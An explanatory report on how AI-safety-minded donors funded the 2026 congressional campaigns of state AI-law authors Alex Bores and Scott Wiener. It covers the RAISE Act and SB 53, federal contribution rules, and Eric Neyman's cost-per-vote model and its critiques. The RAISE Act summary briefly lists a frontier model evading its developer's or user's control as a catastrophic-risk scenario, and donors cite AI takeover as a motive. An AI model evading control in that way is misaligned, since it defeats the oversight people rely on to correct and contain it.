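# Direct contributions to state AI-bill authors running for Congress in 2026

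## Who were the AI-bill authors running for Congress, and how does money reach a candidate?

In the 2026 midterm elections, several state legislators who had written AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives, and people worried about the risks of advanced AI gave money directly to their campaigns. The best known were Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state representative, also ran. All three are Democrats. Many of the donors came from the AI safety community, the researchers, organisations and donors who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

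State legislators had become important in AI policy because Congress had not acted. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Bores's bill in December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto safety rules for the country's leading AI companies while Congress struggled to agree on a federal standard. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Legislators who had passed such laws therefore had reason to run for Congress, which could extend those rules nationwide or cancel them.

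### The legislators and their bills

Wiener began working on AI legislation first. He won his seat in the California Senate in 2016, after five years on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and he wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required AI developers to report on the safety of their models. It also included whistleblower protections and a plan for a state-run cloud computing cluster. Wiener took a more cautious approach in early 2025. According to *The RAISE Act*, a commentary from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, his new bill, SB 53, kept only the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster while a task force appointed by Newsom finished its recommendations. The version Newsom signed in September 2025 again included safety duties.

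Those duties fall mostly on large companies. SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and keeps its heavier requirements for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' statutes, such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model might pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it guards against theft. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines run up to $1 million per violation.

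Bores modeled his bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on SB 1047. He introduced it in the Assembly on 5 March 2025 (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Both chambers passed it that year. Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of California's new law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators bargained some stronger measures back in before she agreed to sign. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

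The amended act requires large developers to write and publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general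 can sue for breaches of these duties.

How much Bores won depends on whether RAISE is compared with California's law or with the bill that New York's legislature first passed. It is stricter than California's law in several respects: developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days (24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by fees on developers, can write further rules. But it lacks California's whistleblower protections, and it is much weaker than the original bill. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The sponsors'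 press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented the same $3 million as an increase, which it is relative to California's law. The amendments also delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, so the law did not yet bind any developer while Bores was campaigning on it.

At the end of October 2026, four months after Bores's primary, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a follow-up bill in New York that would go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that the bill would require independent, state-licensed examiners to check companies' risk assessments, and would let a state office limit the computing power developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

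Rutinel's bill, Colorado's SB 24-205, deals with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems that help make important decisions about them. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from that harm. Developers are legally presumed to have used reasonable care if they take certain steps, such as giving the businesses that deploy a system specified information about it. This duty does not address weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which are the focus of RAISE.

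The legislature's record supports Rutinel's claim to authorship, though he shared it with others. The bill document from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) lists "Titone and Rutinel" as its House sponsors. *Bill Sponsors* (2024), from the state legislation database LegiScan, lists Rutinel as a primary sponsor along with Representative Brianna Titone and Senator Robert Rodriguez. The governor signed the bill on 17 May 2024, before either of the frontier safety laws, but it was slower to take effect. The act gave developers until 1 February 2026 to comply, and by January 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird gave the start date as 30 June.

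These differences help explain why AI safety donors have focused on Bores and Wiener. Eric Neyman, who was raising money for both men and publicly urged these donors to give to them, called them "the two biggest legislative champions for AI safety in the entire country". His fundraising gave him a reason to praise them, but the laws they wrote in New York and California were the first two in the country to regulate frontier developers. Colorado's law addresses a problem that most of the AI safety community does not treat as its first concern.

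### Two safe seats and two kinds of primary

Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns two days apart in October 2025. Both were running in districts where a Democrat was almost certain to win in November, so their main opponents were other Democrats. Their states organise that competition differently, which affected what a donation could do.

New York's 12th congressional district is in Manhattan, and its long-serving Democratic representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. New York holds closed primaries, in which only a party's registered members may vote. The winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the general election. Bores's opponents included Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly who had once worked for Nadler, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher narrowly beat Bores on 23 June 2026. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins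 New York Primary* described the result as putting Lasher "on a flight path to a seat in Congress".

California's 11th district covers most of San Francisco, and Nancy Pelosi had held the seat since 1987. Wiener entered the race before Pelosi had decided whether to retire, and she announced some weeks later that she would. In California's top-two primary, all the candidates appear on one ballot, every voter may choose among them, and the two with the most votes advance to the general election even if they belong to the same party. Eight Democrats, two Republicans and an independent ran in the primary on 2 June 2026. Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* (2026) reported that Wiener advanced along with Chan, a Democratic member of the Board of Supervisors.

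Pelosi had carried the district by 81% to 19% in 2024, so the November election would have been a formality there too if Wiener had faced a Republican. He faced Chan instead, and had to win two competitive elections five months apart. Wiener defeated Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, on 3 November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

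### What happens to a donor's $7,000

A candidate for Congress pays for a campaign from an account called a candidate committee. Money that people give directly to it, within the federal limits, is called hard money. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers these rules and publishes campaign finance reports. For 2025–2026, it let an individual give a candidate $3,500 per election, up from $3,300 in the previous cycle. The primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate up to $7,000 for both (Inside Political Law, *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). Giving the full amount is called maxing out.

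Suppose a donor gave Bores the maximum of $7,000 in a single payment in the autumn of 2025. The law treats this as two gifts of $3,500 for separate elections, and the FEC's *Contribution limits* advises campaigns to have donors state in writing which election each part is for. If the donor doesn't specify, the entire amount counts towards the next election, which at that point was the primary. Half of it would then be over the limit, and the campaign could not keep that half.

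Bores could spend the first $3,500 immediately on staff, leaflets, television or anything else that might help in the June primary. The second $3,500 was for the general election, which he might never reach. The campaign could keep both amounts in the same bank account, but until the primary, its cash on hand had to at least equal the general-election money it had received minus what it had already spent on the general election. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on another campaign sets out this test.

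Bores then lost the primary. A candidate who is out of the general election has no contribution limit for it, so the committee has 60 days from the primary to refund money given for the general election, redesignate it to a different election or reattribute it to a different donor. Redesignation and reattribution in practice require the donor's agreement. For Bores, the deadline was 22 August. His committee could not use the money to pay off debts from the primary. In *AO 2015-16* (2016), an advisory opinion, the FEC considered a losing House candidate's committee that still held $8,000 because four donors had not cashed their refund cheques. The committee wanted to use part of the money to cover the legal and accounting costs those contributions had caused, and the FEC refused. Under the same opinion, a losing campaign must refund general-election gifts even if it has already spent them.

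Our donor could expect $3,500 back, so supporting Bores cost them the other $3,500. A fundraising total announced before a primary can therefore exceed what the campaign is free to spend on winning it. The more a candidate relies on donors who give the maximum, the larger the gap, which can reach half of what those donors gave.

Wiener's campaign could use the same $7,000 differently. Wiener got through the June primary, so the campaign could spend the second $3,500, and anything left over from the first, on the race against Chan. In San Francisco, both halves of the contribution paid for a contest that Wiener might have lost.

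Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. They grew out of the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of January 2010 and a related case, *SpeechNow*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. They may accept money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks. They use it for independent expenditures, typically advertisements that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat, which they may not coordinate with any candidate's campaign. A donor who has given Bores the maximum can still give a super PAC $7,000 or $7 million, because the $3,500 limit does not apply. But the candidate does not control how the super PAC spends the money and may dislike its message.

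A campaign needs 286 people to give the maximum for the primary to match a single million-dollar cheque to a super PAC. In New York's 12th district, super PACs on the two sides of the AI question spent many times that amount. Bores's main opponent was Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation of AI and has funding from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First, a network that favours stronger rules, was on the other side.

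Both kinds of money leave a public record. A candidate committee must name each donor who has given it more than $200 in an election cycle and, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*, report the donor's address, employer and occupation. The employer entries make it possible to count gifts from the staff of a particular AI company. Committees need not name people who give $200 or less, whose gifts the literature on this subject calls small-dollar donations. Super PACs must also disclose their donors, and the FEC requires them to itemise their independent expenditures and name the candidate each one supported or opposed. Candidates file quarterly early in an election year, so a gift that Bores received in January 2026 did not become public until April.

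## Why did AI safety supporters think a donation to Alex Bores was worth making?

The fullest public case for giving to Bores appeared on 20 October 2025, the day he announced his campaign. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) estimated that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost $85,000 in launch-day donations, or $105,000 in donations later in 2025. He also estimated that Bores's election would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. The cost figures come from a small statistical model that includes several guesses. The 1-in-5,000 figure is entirely guesswork, and Neyman invited readers to substitute their own numbers.

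Some people gave because of arguments like this. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* was written by a donor who gave the legal maximum after reading an essay on how cost-effective such donations were. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), another donor recalls deciding to give after reading Neyman's analysis and talking briefly with Bores. That donor later concluded that political donations should be their main form of giving.

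### Why a candidate, and why Bores?

Part of the attraction was that someone with a few thousand dollars of ordinary savings could fill a gap that large charitable funders could not. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, says that more than half of effective altruist funding comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz can give a candidate only $7,000, the same as anyone else. *Coming Around To Political Donations* adds that a lot of money intended for good causes is in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that cannot give to candidates.

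The law let those same rich funders give millions to a super PAC, so the argument depends on a dollar being worth more to the campaign than to an outside group. Thing of Things gives several reasons why it would be. Candidates pay lower advertising rates than outside groups. They can plan their spending around a single strategy and their own polling, while a super PAC works separately and may repeat work the campaign has already done. House members also pay "dues" to their party out of hard money, and those who raise more are better placed to win powerful positions. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, said in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) that an outside group's mistake can also hurt the candidate it is trying to help. Neyman guessed that a super PAC dollar was worth about a quarter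 of an early dollar given to the campaign.

Neyman favoured Bores mainly because of how he had passed the RAISE Act. In Albany, a bill gets a vote only if the chamber leaders allow it, and technology companies were lobbying hard against this one. Neyman believed that Bores had used up much of his goodwill with those leaders to get it through. AI policy experts who had worked with Bores told Neyman that he understood the technical details, and Bores had a master's degree in computer science. Bores also held views that appealed to many effective altruists. For example, he had sought state money for research on alternative proteins, and he wanted Congress to limit presidential power. Neyman's few reservations concerned Bores's several years at the data company Palantir, which Bores said he left over its work with the immigration agency ICE, and his union ties, which suggested that he might be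 further left than Neyman would like.

Bores had already won a local election, and *Coming Around To Political Donations* concludes that this matters a great deal. The donor who wrote it had also given to Carrick Flynn, an earlier congressional candidate whom some effective altruists backed for his work on pandemic preparedness. The donor reached this conclusion after Flynn lost, "and not for lack of funding".

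### What does one percentage point cost?

Neyman modelled only the Democratic primary because it would in effect decide the seat. A little extra money changes the result only if Bores would otherwise have lost narrowly. Neyman therefore needed to know how likely a narrow loss was and how much it would cost to win enough votes to reverse it.

Neyman began with a deliberately simple model in which the winner's lead over the runner-up was equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 percentage points. This gives a 1 in 30 chance of a lead below one point. Three well-known candidates were in the race at the time, Bores, Lasher and the city council member Erik Bottcher, so Neyman gave Bores a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two in such a close finish, and then an even chance of being the one who lost. Multiplying 1/30 by 2/3 and 1/2 gives 1/90, or about a 1.1% chance that Bores would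 lose by less than a point.

Neyman then tried a more realistic model. He guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, Bottcher 15% and minor candidates the other 25%. To represent his uncertainty, he used a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 100%, with parameters of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The relative sizes of these numbers set the average shares, and their total sets how much the shares vary. Here the total is 10, which gives Bores's share a standard deviation of about 13 points, so results of 12% or 38% would not be surprising. Bores lost by less than a point in about 1.45% of the elections this model produced, and Neyman adopted that figure. He found that reasonable changes to the inputs made little difference.

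About 90,000 people had voted in recent primaries in the district, so 1,000 votes were about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying 1.45% by 1.1 gives a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

Neyman also thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning, against 50% to 60% for Lasher. This calculation uses neither figure because it depends on the chance of a near miss, which may be reasonable even for an underdog. Neyman didn't think it would matter much if Jack Schlossberg entered the race, as he later did. A fourth strong candidate would make a close finish more likely but Bores less likely to be one of the top two, and Neyman expected the two effects to roughly cancel out.

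The cost of a vote was much harder to estimate. Neyman usually assumes that in a primary with little media attention, a campaign can gain one vote by spending another $100 on advertisements and leaflets. He admitted that he had no good source for this figure. He based it on his own sense of what primaries cost and on numbers that experts mention casually, then checked it with people he trusted. He tripled it to $300 for Bores because advertising in New York is expensive and he expected all the campaigns in a wealthy Manhattan district to be well funded, which makes each extra dollar less useful. He thought $300 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

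A "vote" here means a one-vote improvement in Bores's position. Advertising usually produces one by persuading someone to switch candidates, not by getting an extra person to the polls. Taking a voter from the front-runner narrows the gap by two, so Neyman treated persuading 0.6 of a person, on average, as equivalent to gaining one new voter. More people can be persuaded in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party, than in a general election. A commenter on the post guessed that an extra vote in a close general election costs about $2,500.

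At $300 each, 1,000 extra votes would cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of changing the result, which is about $190,000 per percentage point. A gift of $3,500 would gain about twelve votes, which matter only if Bores would otherwise lose by less than that. The chance of such a close result is smaller in about the same proportion as the gift, so the same rate applies to an individual donor.

### Why early money was supposed to count double

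The $190,000 figure covers only what money can buy in advertising. Neyman thought early donations also showed politicians and unions that Bores was a serious candidate. Potential endorsers look for signs of strength because they want to have supported the eventual winner and don't want to waste an endorsement on someone with no chance. Fundraising totals are one of the few signs available months before the vote. A large total may also persuade possible rivals not to run.

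Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used the low end, counting money given in 2025 as worth twice as much as money given in 2026, because operatives benefit from making donors feel that a gift is urgent. He counted money given on launch day as worth 2.5 times as much, because campaigns often announce their first-day total in a press release. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record, and Neyman thought that beating it would change how people saw Bores's campaign. He published the post on the morning of Bores's launch and asked readers who felt able to decide quickly to give that day.

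The multiplier also affected how much each person should give. A donor who gave $7,000 would get $3,500 back if Bores lost, but the full amount would count towards his published fundraising total. Neyman estimated an 80% chance that the second $3,500 would be refunded, so its expected cost was $700. If half the value of an early gift lay in showing the campaign's strength, the second $3,500 would achieve about half as much as the first at a fifth of the expected cost. Neyman concluded that a donor who could afford $7,000 should probably give that much.

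Neyman's last adjustment was for the possibility that a large fundraising total would provoke Bores's opponents. The industry-funded network Leading the Future had recently formed with $100 million. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that the network would oppose Bores anyway, in which case it would spend about $300,000 more if Bores raised an extra $1 million. He added a 5% chance that the extra money would bring the network into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted super PAC dollars at a quarter of their face value, so the two effects would cancel out about 6% and 2.5% of the benefit of the donations. He rounded the total up to 10%.

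The table shows how the adjustments combine. Neyman published the final figures for 2025, and the 2026 column follows from the same inputs.

| | Launch day | Rest of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for early money | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per point with the multiplier | $75,000 | $95,000 | $190,000 |
| Cost per point with the 10% discount too | $85,000 | $105,000 | $210,000 |

At this stage of the post, Neyman wrote that he was dividing $210,000 by the multipliers, but the $75,000 and $95,000 he reported come from dividing $190,000. The $210,000 figure already includes the 10% discount, as the last column shows. The slip does not affect his final figures, which apply the discount only once.

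Of these inputs, only turnout came directly from data. The chance of a narrow loss came from a model built on guessed vote shares. The cost of a vote, the value of early money and the opposition discount were personal judgments. The discount proved the easiest to test. The day after Bores lost, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had made him its top target.

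### What would a seat in Congress be worth?

Whether $85,000 a point was a good price depended on how much one House member could do about AI, and Neyman thought Bores could do quite a lot. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion a year, and individual members can sometimes direct a small part of it. A member who put AI safety first might get $1 billion for it into a spending bill. After allowing for the likelihood of failure, Neyman estimated that electing Bores would add about $50 million a year to funding for technical safety research.

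Bores could also influence AI bills that other members wrote. Neyman thought Bores might be the only person in Congress who both made AI safety a priority and knew the subject well, and expected colleagues to listen to him for that reason. Neyman believed that a major federal safety law could not pass in 2025, but might later if the public became more frightened of AI or a more sympathetic president took office in 2029. Bores could then sponsor a national equivalent of SB 1047.

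Bores might also rise to a more powerful office. Neyman estimated that if Bores won the House seat, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. A commerce secretary, for example, could considerably influence an administration's AI policy. Neyman attributed perhaps half of Bores's expected impact to routes outside Congress.

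Finally, if Bores won despite heavily funded industry opposition, more legislators might be willing to write bills like his. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* said his opponents wanted to show that "standing up for AI regulation is political suicide".

To turn these possibilities into a number, Neyman multiplied four guesses:

- Existential risk would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government made generally wise or generally unwise decisions about AI.
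- Congress accounts for about 10% of what the government does on AI, weighted by importance.
- Having Bores as a member would make Congress about 2% better on AI.
- His possible influence outside Congress doubles the total.

The product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. None of the four inputs is based on data, and errors in them multiply. The 2% is especially generous. Neyman credited a new member with almost nine times an equal share of the House's 435 seats (about 0.23%), on the grounds that so few members specialised in AI.

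### How did this compare with other ways to give?

At $85,000 per point, a hundred points come to $8.5 million. Neyman stressed that spending that much would not guarantee Bores's victory, because each further dollar would do less. He used the figure to compare small gifts with other uses of money. One commenter extended the calculation and found that donations to Bores would cut existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point for every $4 million to $5 million given. The commenter had seen others treat $100 million for the same reduction as a good bet.

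By these estimates, a single donor's launch-day gift of $7,000 would raise Bores's chances by about 0.08 points, and so lower existential risk by about 1 in 6 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the gift would save more than a thousand lives on average. It would still save more than ten if the 1-in-5,000 figure were a hundred times too high. This helps explain why people who accepted the general approach could act on such rough numbers, and why Neyman thought the gift compared well with charities outside AI safety even without counting future generations.

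Neyman also thought donating to Bores was better than funding technical research on AI safety, because wealthy funders had already paid for much of the best work. Training people for government was a closer comparison. His "admittedly wild guess" was that starting one additional career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought ten typical careers would probably do substantially less good than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. He rated donating to Bores two to three times better than the next-best political opportunity he knew of. Two days later, he rated launch-day donations to Wiener about 75% as good as launch-day donations to Bores.

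Neyman's claims became stronger in December, when he wrote that gifts to Bores that month were about 25 times better than gifts to standard AI safety charities, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. He put the figure at about 10 for donors who cared only about preventing AI from taking control from humans.

The gap between 25 and 10 comes from Neyman's unusual view of the future. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future would then go extremely well at only 20%. He measured success by multiplying the two, so adding a point to the 20% is worth almost four times as much as adding a point to the 75%. Neyman therefore gave a lot of weight to having competent and honest people in power after advanced AI arrives, and Bores had struck him as both. A donor who is more worried about takeover, or less impressed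 by Bores's character, would arrive at a smaller number.

Donating could also keep someone from getting a government job. Federal records would show the gift, and Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably discriminating against Democratic donors when hiring for some posts. For an AI safety researcher, he estimated a 50% chance that a future administration would do this and a 20% chance that the gift would then keep the researcher from getting a job, or 10% overall. He weighed this against the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores and similar amounts to the few comparable candidates who might come along later, which he valued as much as a 0.2 percentage point increase in Bores's chance of winning.

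Giving therefore does more good than harm if *p* × *r* is below 2%, where *p* is the chance that the researcher will want a government job and *r* is the good the researcher would do there as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. Neyman thought that *p* × *r* was at most about 0.3% for typical technical researchers, so he concluded that they should give. He estimated that policy researchers were twice as likely to lose a government job over a donation and much more likely to want one. He considered their decision close, and advised those seriously seeking federal jobs not to give unless they already had a record of Democratic donations.

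Readers disagreed about this risk. Under Neyman's post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, one commenter argued that employers do not look up donations, and that a visible bloc of AI safety donors would make politicians take the issue more seriously, as had happened with environmentalism. Another called the claim about employers irresponsible advice for anyone considering government work, and had heard from people working in government that the administration was checking for past support of Democrats. The first commenter softened the claim slightly, but still thought that very few people had reason not to give.

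### How well did the estimate survive checking?

*Epistemic Spot Check* (Dickens, 2025) was the most careful check. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain inputs. Neyman had used a single number for each input and added an overall range at the end. Dickens gave most inputs their own ranges, so the uncertainty in each would carry through to the answer.

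Dickens accepted the model's structure, including the uniform distribution, and agreed that a turnout of 90,000 was reasonable. Turnout had been 17,000 in 2016 and 45,000 in 2018, then close to 90,000 in 2020, 2022 and 2024, a jump Dickens could not explain.

The replication gave a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, meaning that Dickens thought the true cost was as likely to be inside that range as outside it. Neyman's 50% interval was $40,000 to $170,000 for gifts on launch day. Dickens's figures are for gifts later in 2025, for which Dickens inferred that Neyman's range would be about $49,000 to $210,000. The two ranges differ mostly at the upper end, where Dickens allowed for the possibility that donations were much less effective than Neyman thought.

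Most of the extra width came from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. In fifteen minutes of searching, Dickens found Bombardini and Trebbi's *Votes or Money?* (2007), which estimated $145 per vote, in prices now decades old, from congressional general elections between 1990 and 2000. Gerber's *Does Campaign Spending Work?* (2004) reported that campaign mailings changed one vote for every twelve households, but Dickens did not believe this result because it would make votes so cheap. Dickens kept Neyman's $300 as a reasonable central guess, but used a range whose upper quartile was ten times its lower quartile. Dickens thought another five to ten hours of research could narrow the range. Thing of Things was more pessimistic: "No one really knows how much it costs to flip a vote".

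Dickens also suspected that the 10% discount for provoked opposition was too low, but had no evidence for a better figure and kept it as the central value. Dickens took some reassurance from the mistaken belief that super PACs cannot directly advertise for or against particular candidates. Such advertisements are most of what super PACs pay for, so the discount probably deserved more doubt than Dickens gave it.

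The replication shows that Neyman's arithmetic holds up and that his range was too narrow. It is much weaker evidence that donations worked this well, because Dickens mostly started from Neyman's own inputs. It also estimates only the effect on the chance of winning. Dickens pointed out that donors care about preventing extinction, and left that much harder calculation for later.

In November 2025, a month after Bores launched his campaign, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10.5% chance of winning the nomination, about half Neyman's estimate. He had raised about $1.2 million at his launch. Dividing that by roughly ten points gives a cruder estimate of about $120,000 per point, higher than Neyman's $85,000 but within his range.

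This calculation favors the donors because it assumes that Bores would have had no chance without the money. It also gives the average effect of the first $1.2 million, whereas someone deciding whether to donate needs to know the effect of the next dollar. And the market was thin, with only $48,000 traded. The price movements are perhaps more informative. After fluctuating for two days at the launch, the price settled at about 10% and stayed there even when Leading the Future announced it would target Bores. Neither his early fundraising nor the threat of millions in hostile spending seems to have had much lasting effect on what traders expected.

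### Would Bores support stronger measures?

Some people who shared Neyman's fears about AI doubted that Bores was the right person to act on them. One commenter on Neyman's post read through Bores's social media and found a thread praising California's SB 53. In it, Bores wrote that America's AI needed to be safe and trustworthy to win the AI race, and that "pro-safety is the pro-innovation position".

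The commenter believed that humanity's best hope was for governments to ban frontier AI development until someone worked out how to make it safe. Racing to build AI makes a ban less likely. The commenter also thought the slogan was false. Companies would choose safety without a law if it were the most profitable course, and if it were not, safety rules must hold innovation back to some extent. An average Democrat with no strong views on AI might go along with a ban if public opinion moved that way, while someone committed to innovation might resist it. Bores could then be worse on this question than whoever would otherwise hold the seat. The commenter acknowledged that politicians often have to say such things, and found the thread troubling but not decisive.

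Others replied that companies do not always act in their own long-term interest, and that profit and innovation are different things. Each company may gain by cutting corners on safety even when a disaster would turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. A company may also want a rule that binds everyone but be unwilling to bear the cost alone, just as a billionaire can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying more.

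These replies are convincing on the economics, because a safety law can help an industry that would otherwise damage itself. They do not show whether Bores would vote for a ban. His record is somewhat reassuring, since the original RAISE bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That goes well beyond requiring companies to publish safety plans, but is far from stopping development.

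In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens called Bores's and Wiener's state laws a step in the right direction but "far too weak to prevent extinction", and asked how likely either man was to sponsor something stronger. Dickens also worried that they might make AI safety a partisan issue or handle the politics badly. Dickens left open whether to donate to either candidate, but thought Congress needed AI safety advocates because otherwise nobody would sponsor AI safety bills.

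How much a donor should worry about this depends on what they think weak laws lead to. If modest rules make stricter ones easier to pass later, Bores was a good choice even for someone who wanted a ban. If modest rules satisfy the demand for action and nothing further happens, a possibility Neyman's estimate did not include, the 2% improvement he expected in Congress could be close to zero or even negative.

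### The April 2026 revision

In April, two months before the primary, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30% in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), but he thought each donation now achieved much less. He expected $3,500 to gain Bores about five votes, compared with twelve in October, and to raise his chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. On launch day, the same donation would have raised it by about 0.04 points. By the new estimate, raising Bores's chance by one percentage point would cost $300,000 or more.

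Much of the drop was predictable. The last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary had passed on 31 March, so new gifts could no longer help Bores show strength to potential endorsers. This removed the 2.5 multiplier for launch-day money and most of the reason to give the general-election $3,500. Neyman now recommended giving $3,500 instead of $7,000.

Neyman cut his estimate by a further factor of about 2.5 for two reasons. Bores had raised somewhat more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending far more, so voters were already seeing a great deal of advertising and a little more would have less effect. Neyman had also become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general. But the contest had stayed close, which made a margin of under 1,000 votes more likely and raised the value of a donation by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 0.04 points by 2.5 twice and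 multiplying by 1.5 gives roughly 0.01.

Neyman's footnote explaining this originally described the new estimate as slightly larger than the old one, when it was about a quarter of the size. After a reader pointed this out, Neyman replied that he had meant only that a close result had become more likely, and he expanded the footnote to list all the changes.

Gaining a vote through donations cost about $700, so volunteering seemed a competitive alternative. Neyman guessed that it took five to ten hours of phoning or knocking on doors to gain one vote, and suggested that people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour should volunteer instead of donating. Persuading friends who lived in the district might take only an hour or so per vote.

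Neyman still thought that giving to Bores was substantially more cost-effective than any other donation then available for making AI go well, partly because he now thought a win would be worth more. Leading the Future's attacks had drawn national attention to Bores, and Neyman now expected House Democrats to treat him as a leader on AI from his first term. The publicity also made Bores more likely to reach higher office. Contacts in Washington had told Neyman that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions in case the super PAC attacked them next. He did not think that one close primary would reveal much about the network's real power, but he expected politicians to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss. He did not say how much any of this added to the value of a win, so his April estimate has no figure comparable to the 1 in 5,000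 he gave in October.

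## How did AI safety donors organise their giving?

Neyman did most of the public organising. His appeal for Bores appeared on 20 October 2025 on his blog, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. A similar appeal for Wiener followed on 22 October. Readers decided for themselves whether to give, and donated through a link from which the campaign could tell why they were giving. Some later canvassed in Manhattan. Neyman also offered private recommendations on request, so the public posts show only part of the effort.

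### Two appeals in three days

*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* asked readers to review the case for Bores, consider how a public donation might affect their careers and, if still willing, give $7,000 that same day. Only US citizens and permanent residents could donate. Card payments through ActBlue, the platform many Democratic campaigns use to collect donations online, went through immediately, while a cheque or bank transfer might take more than 24 hours and miss the first-day total.

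Neyman apologised for the hurry and called $7,000 "a big, unfair ask" of people who had heard of the candidate only that day. He advised anyone who felt unable to judge the case to wait, even though he thought this would make their gift about 20% less effective, because he wanted donors to keep the habit of thinking for themselves. He also reminded them that Bores was the underdog, and said people who would feel burned by a loss should take that into account.

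He asked donors to use his link to a separate ActBlue page instead of giving through Bores's website, so the campaign could tell that the money came from someone who cared about AI safety. One reader asked whether donors should also email the campaign to explain themselves. The reader noted that about 143 gifts of $7,000 add up to $1 million, so AI safety donors might be a large share of Bores's biggest supporters, and it would be a pity if he didn't know. Another reader replied that the campaign could already tell from the link.

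The San Francisco Standard reported that 20 Anthropic employees and 8 OpenAI employees gave Bores about $173,000 on a single day in October. The OpenAI employees could have given at most $56,000 of that, so the Anthropic employees must have given at least $117,000. Transformer put Anthropic employees' gifts to Bores at $186,000 by the end of March 2026, so more than 60% of their gifts by value arrived on that one day. A launch-day appeal would produce this pattern, although colleagues may also have persuaded one another.

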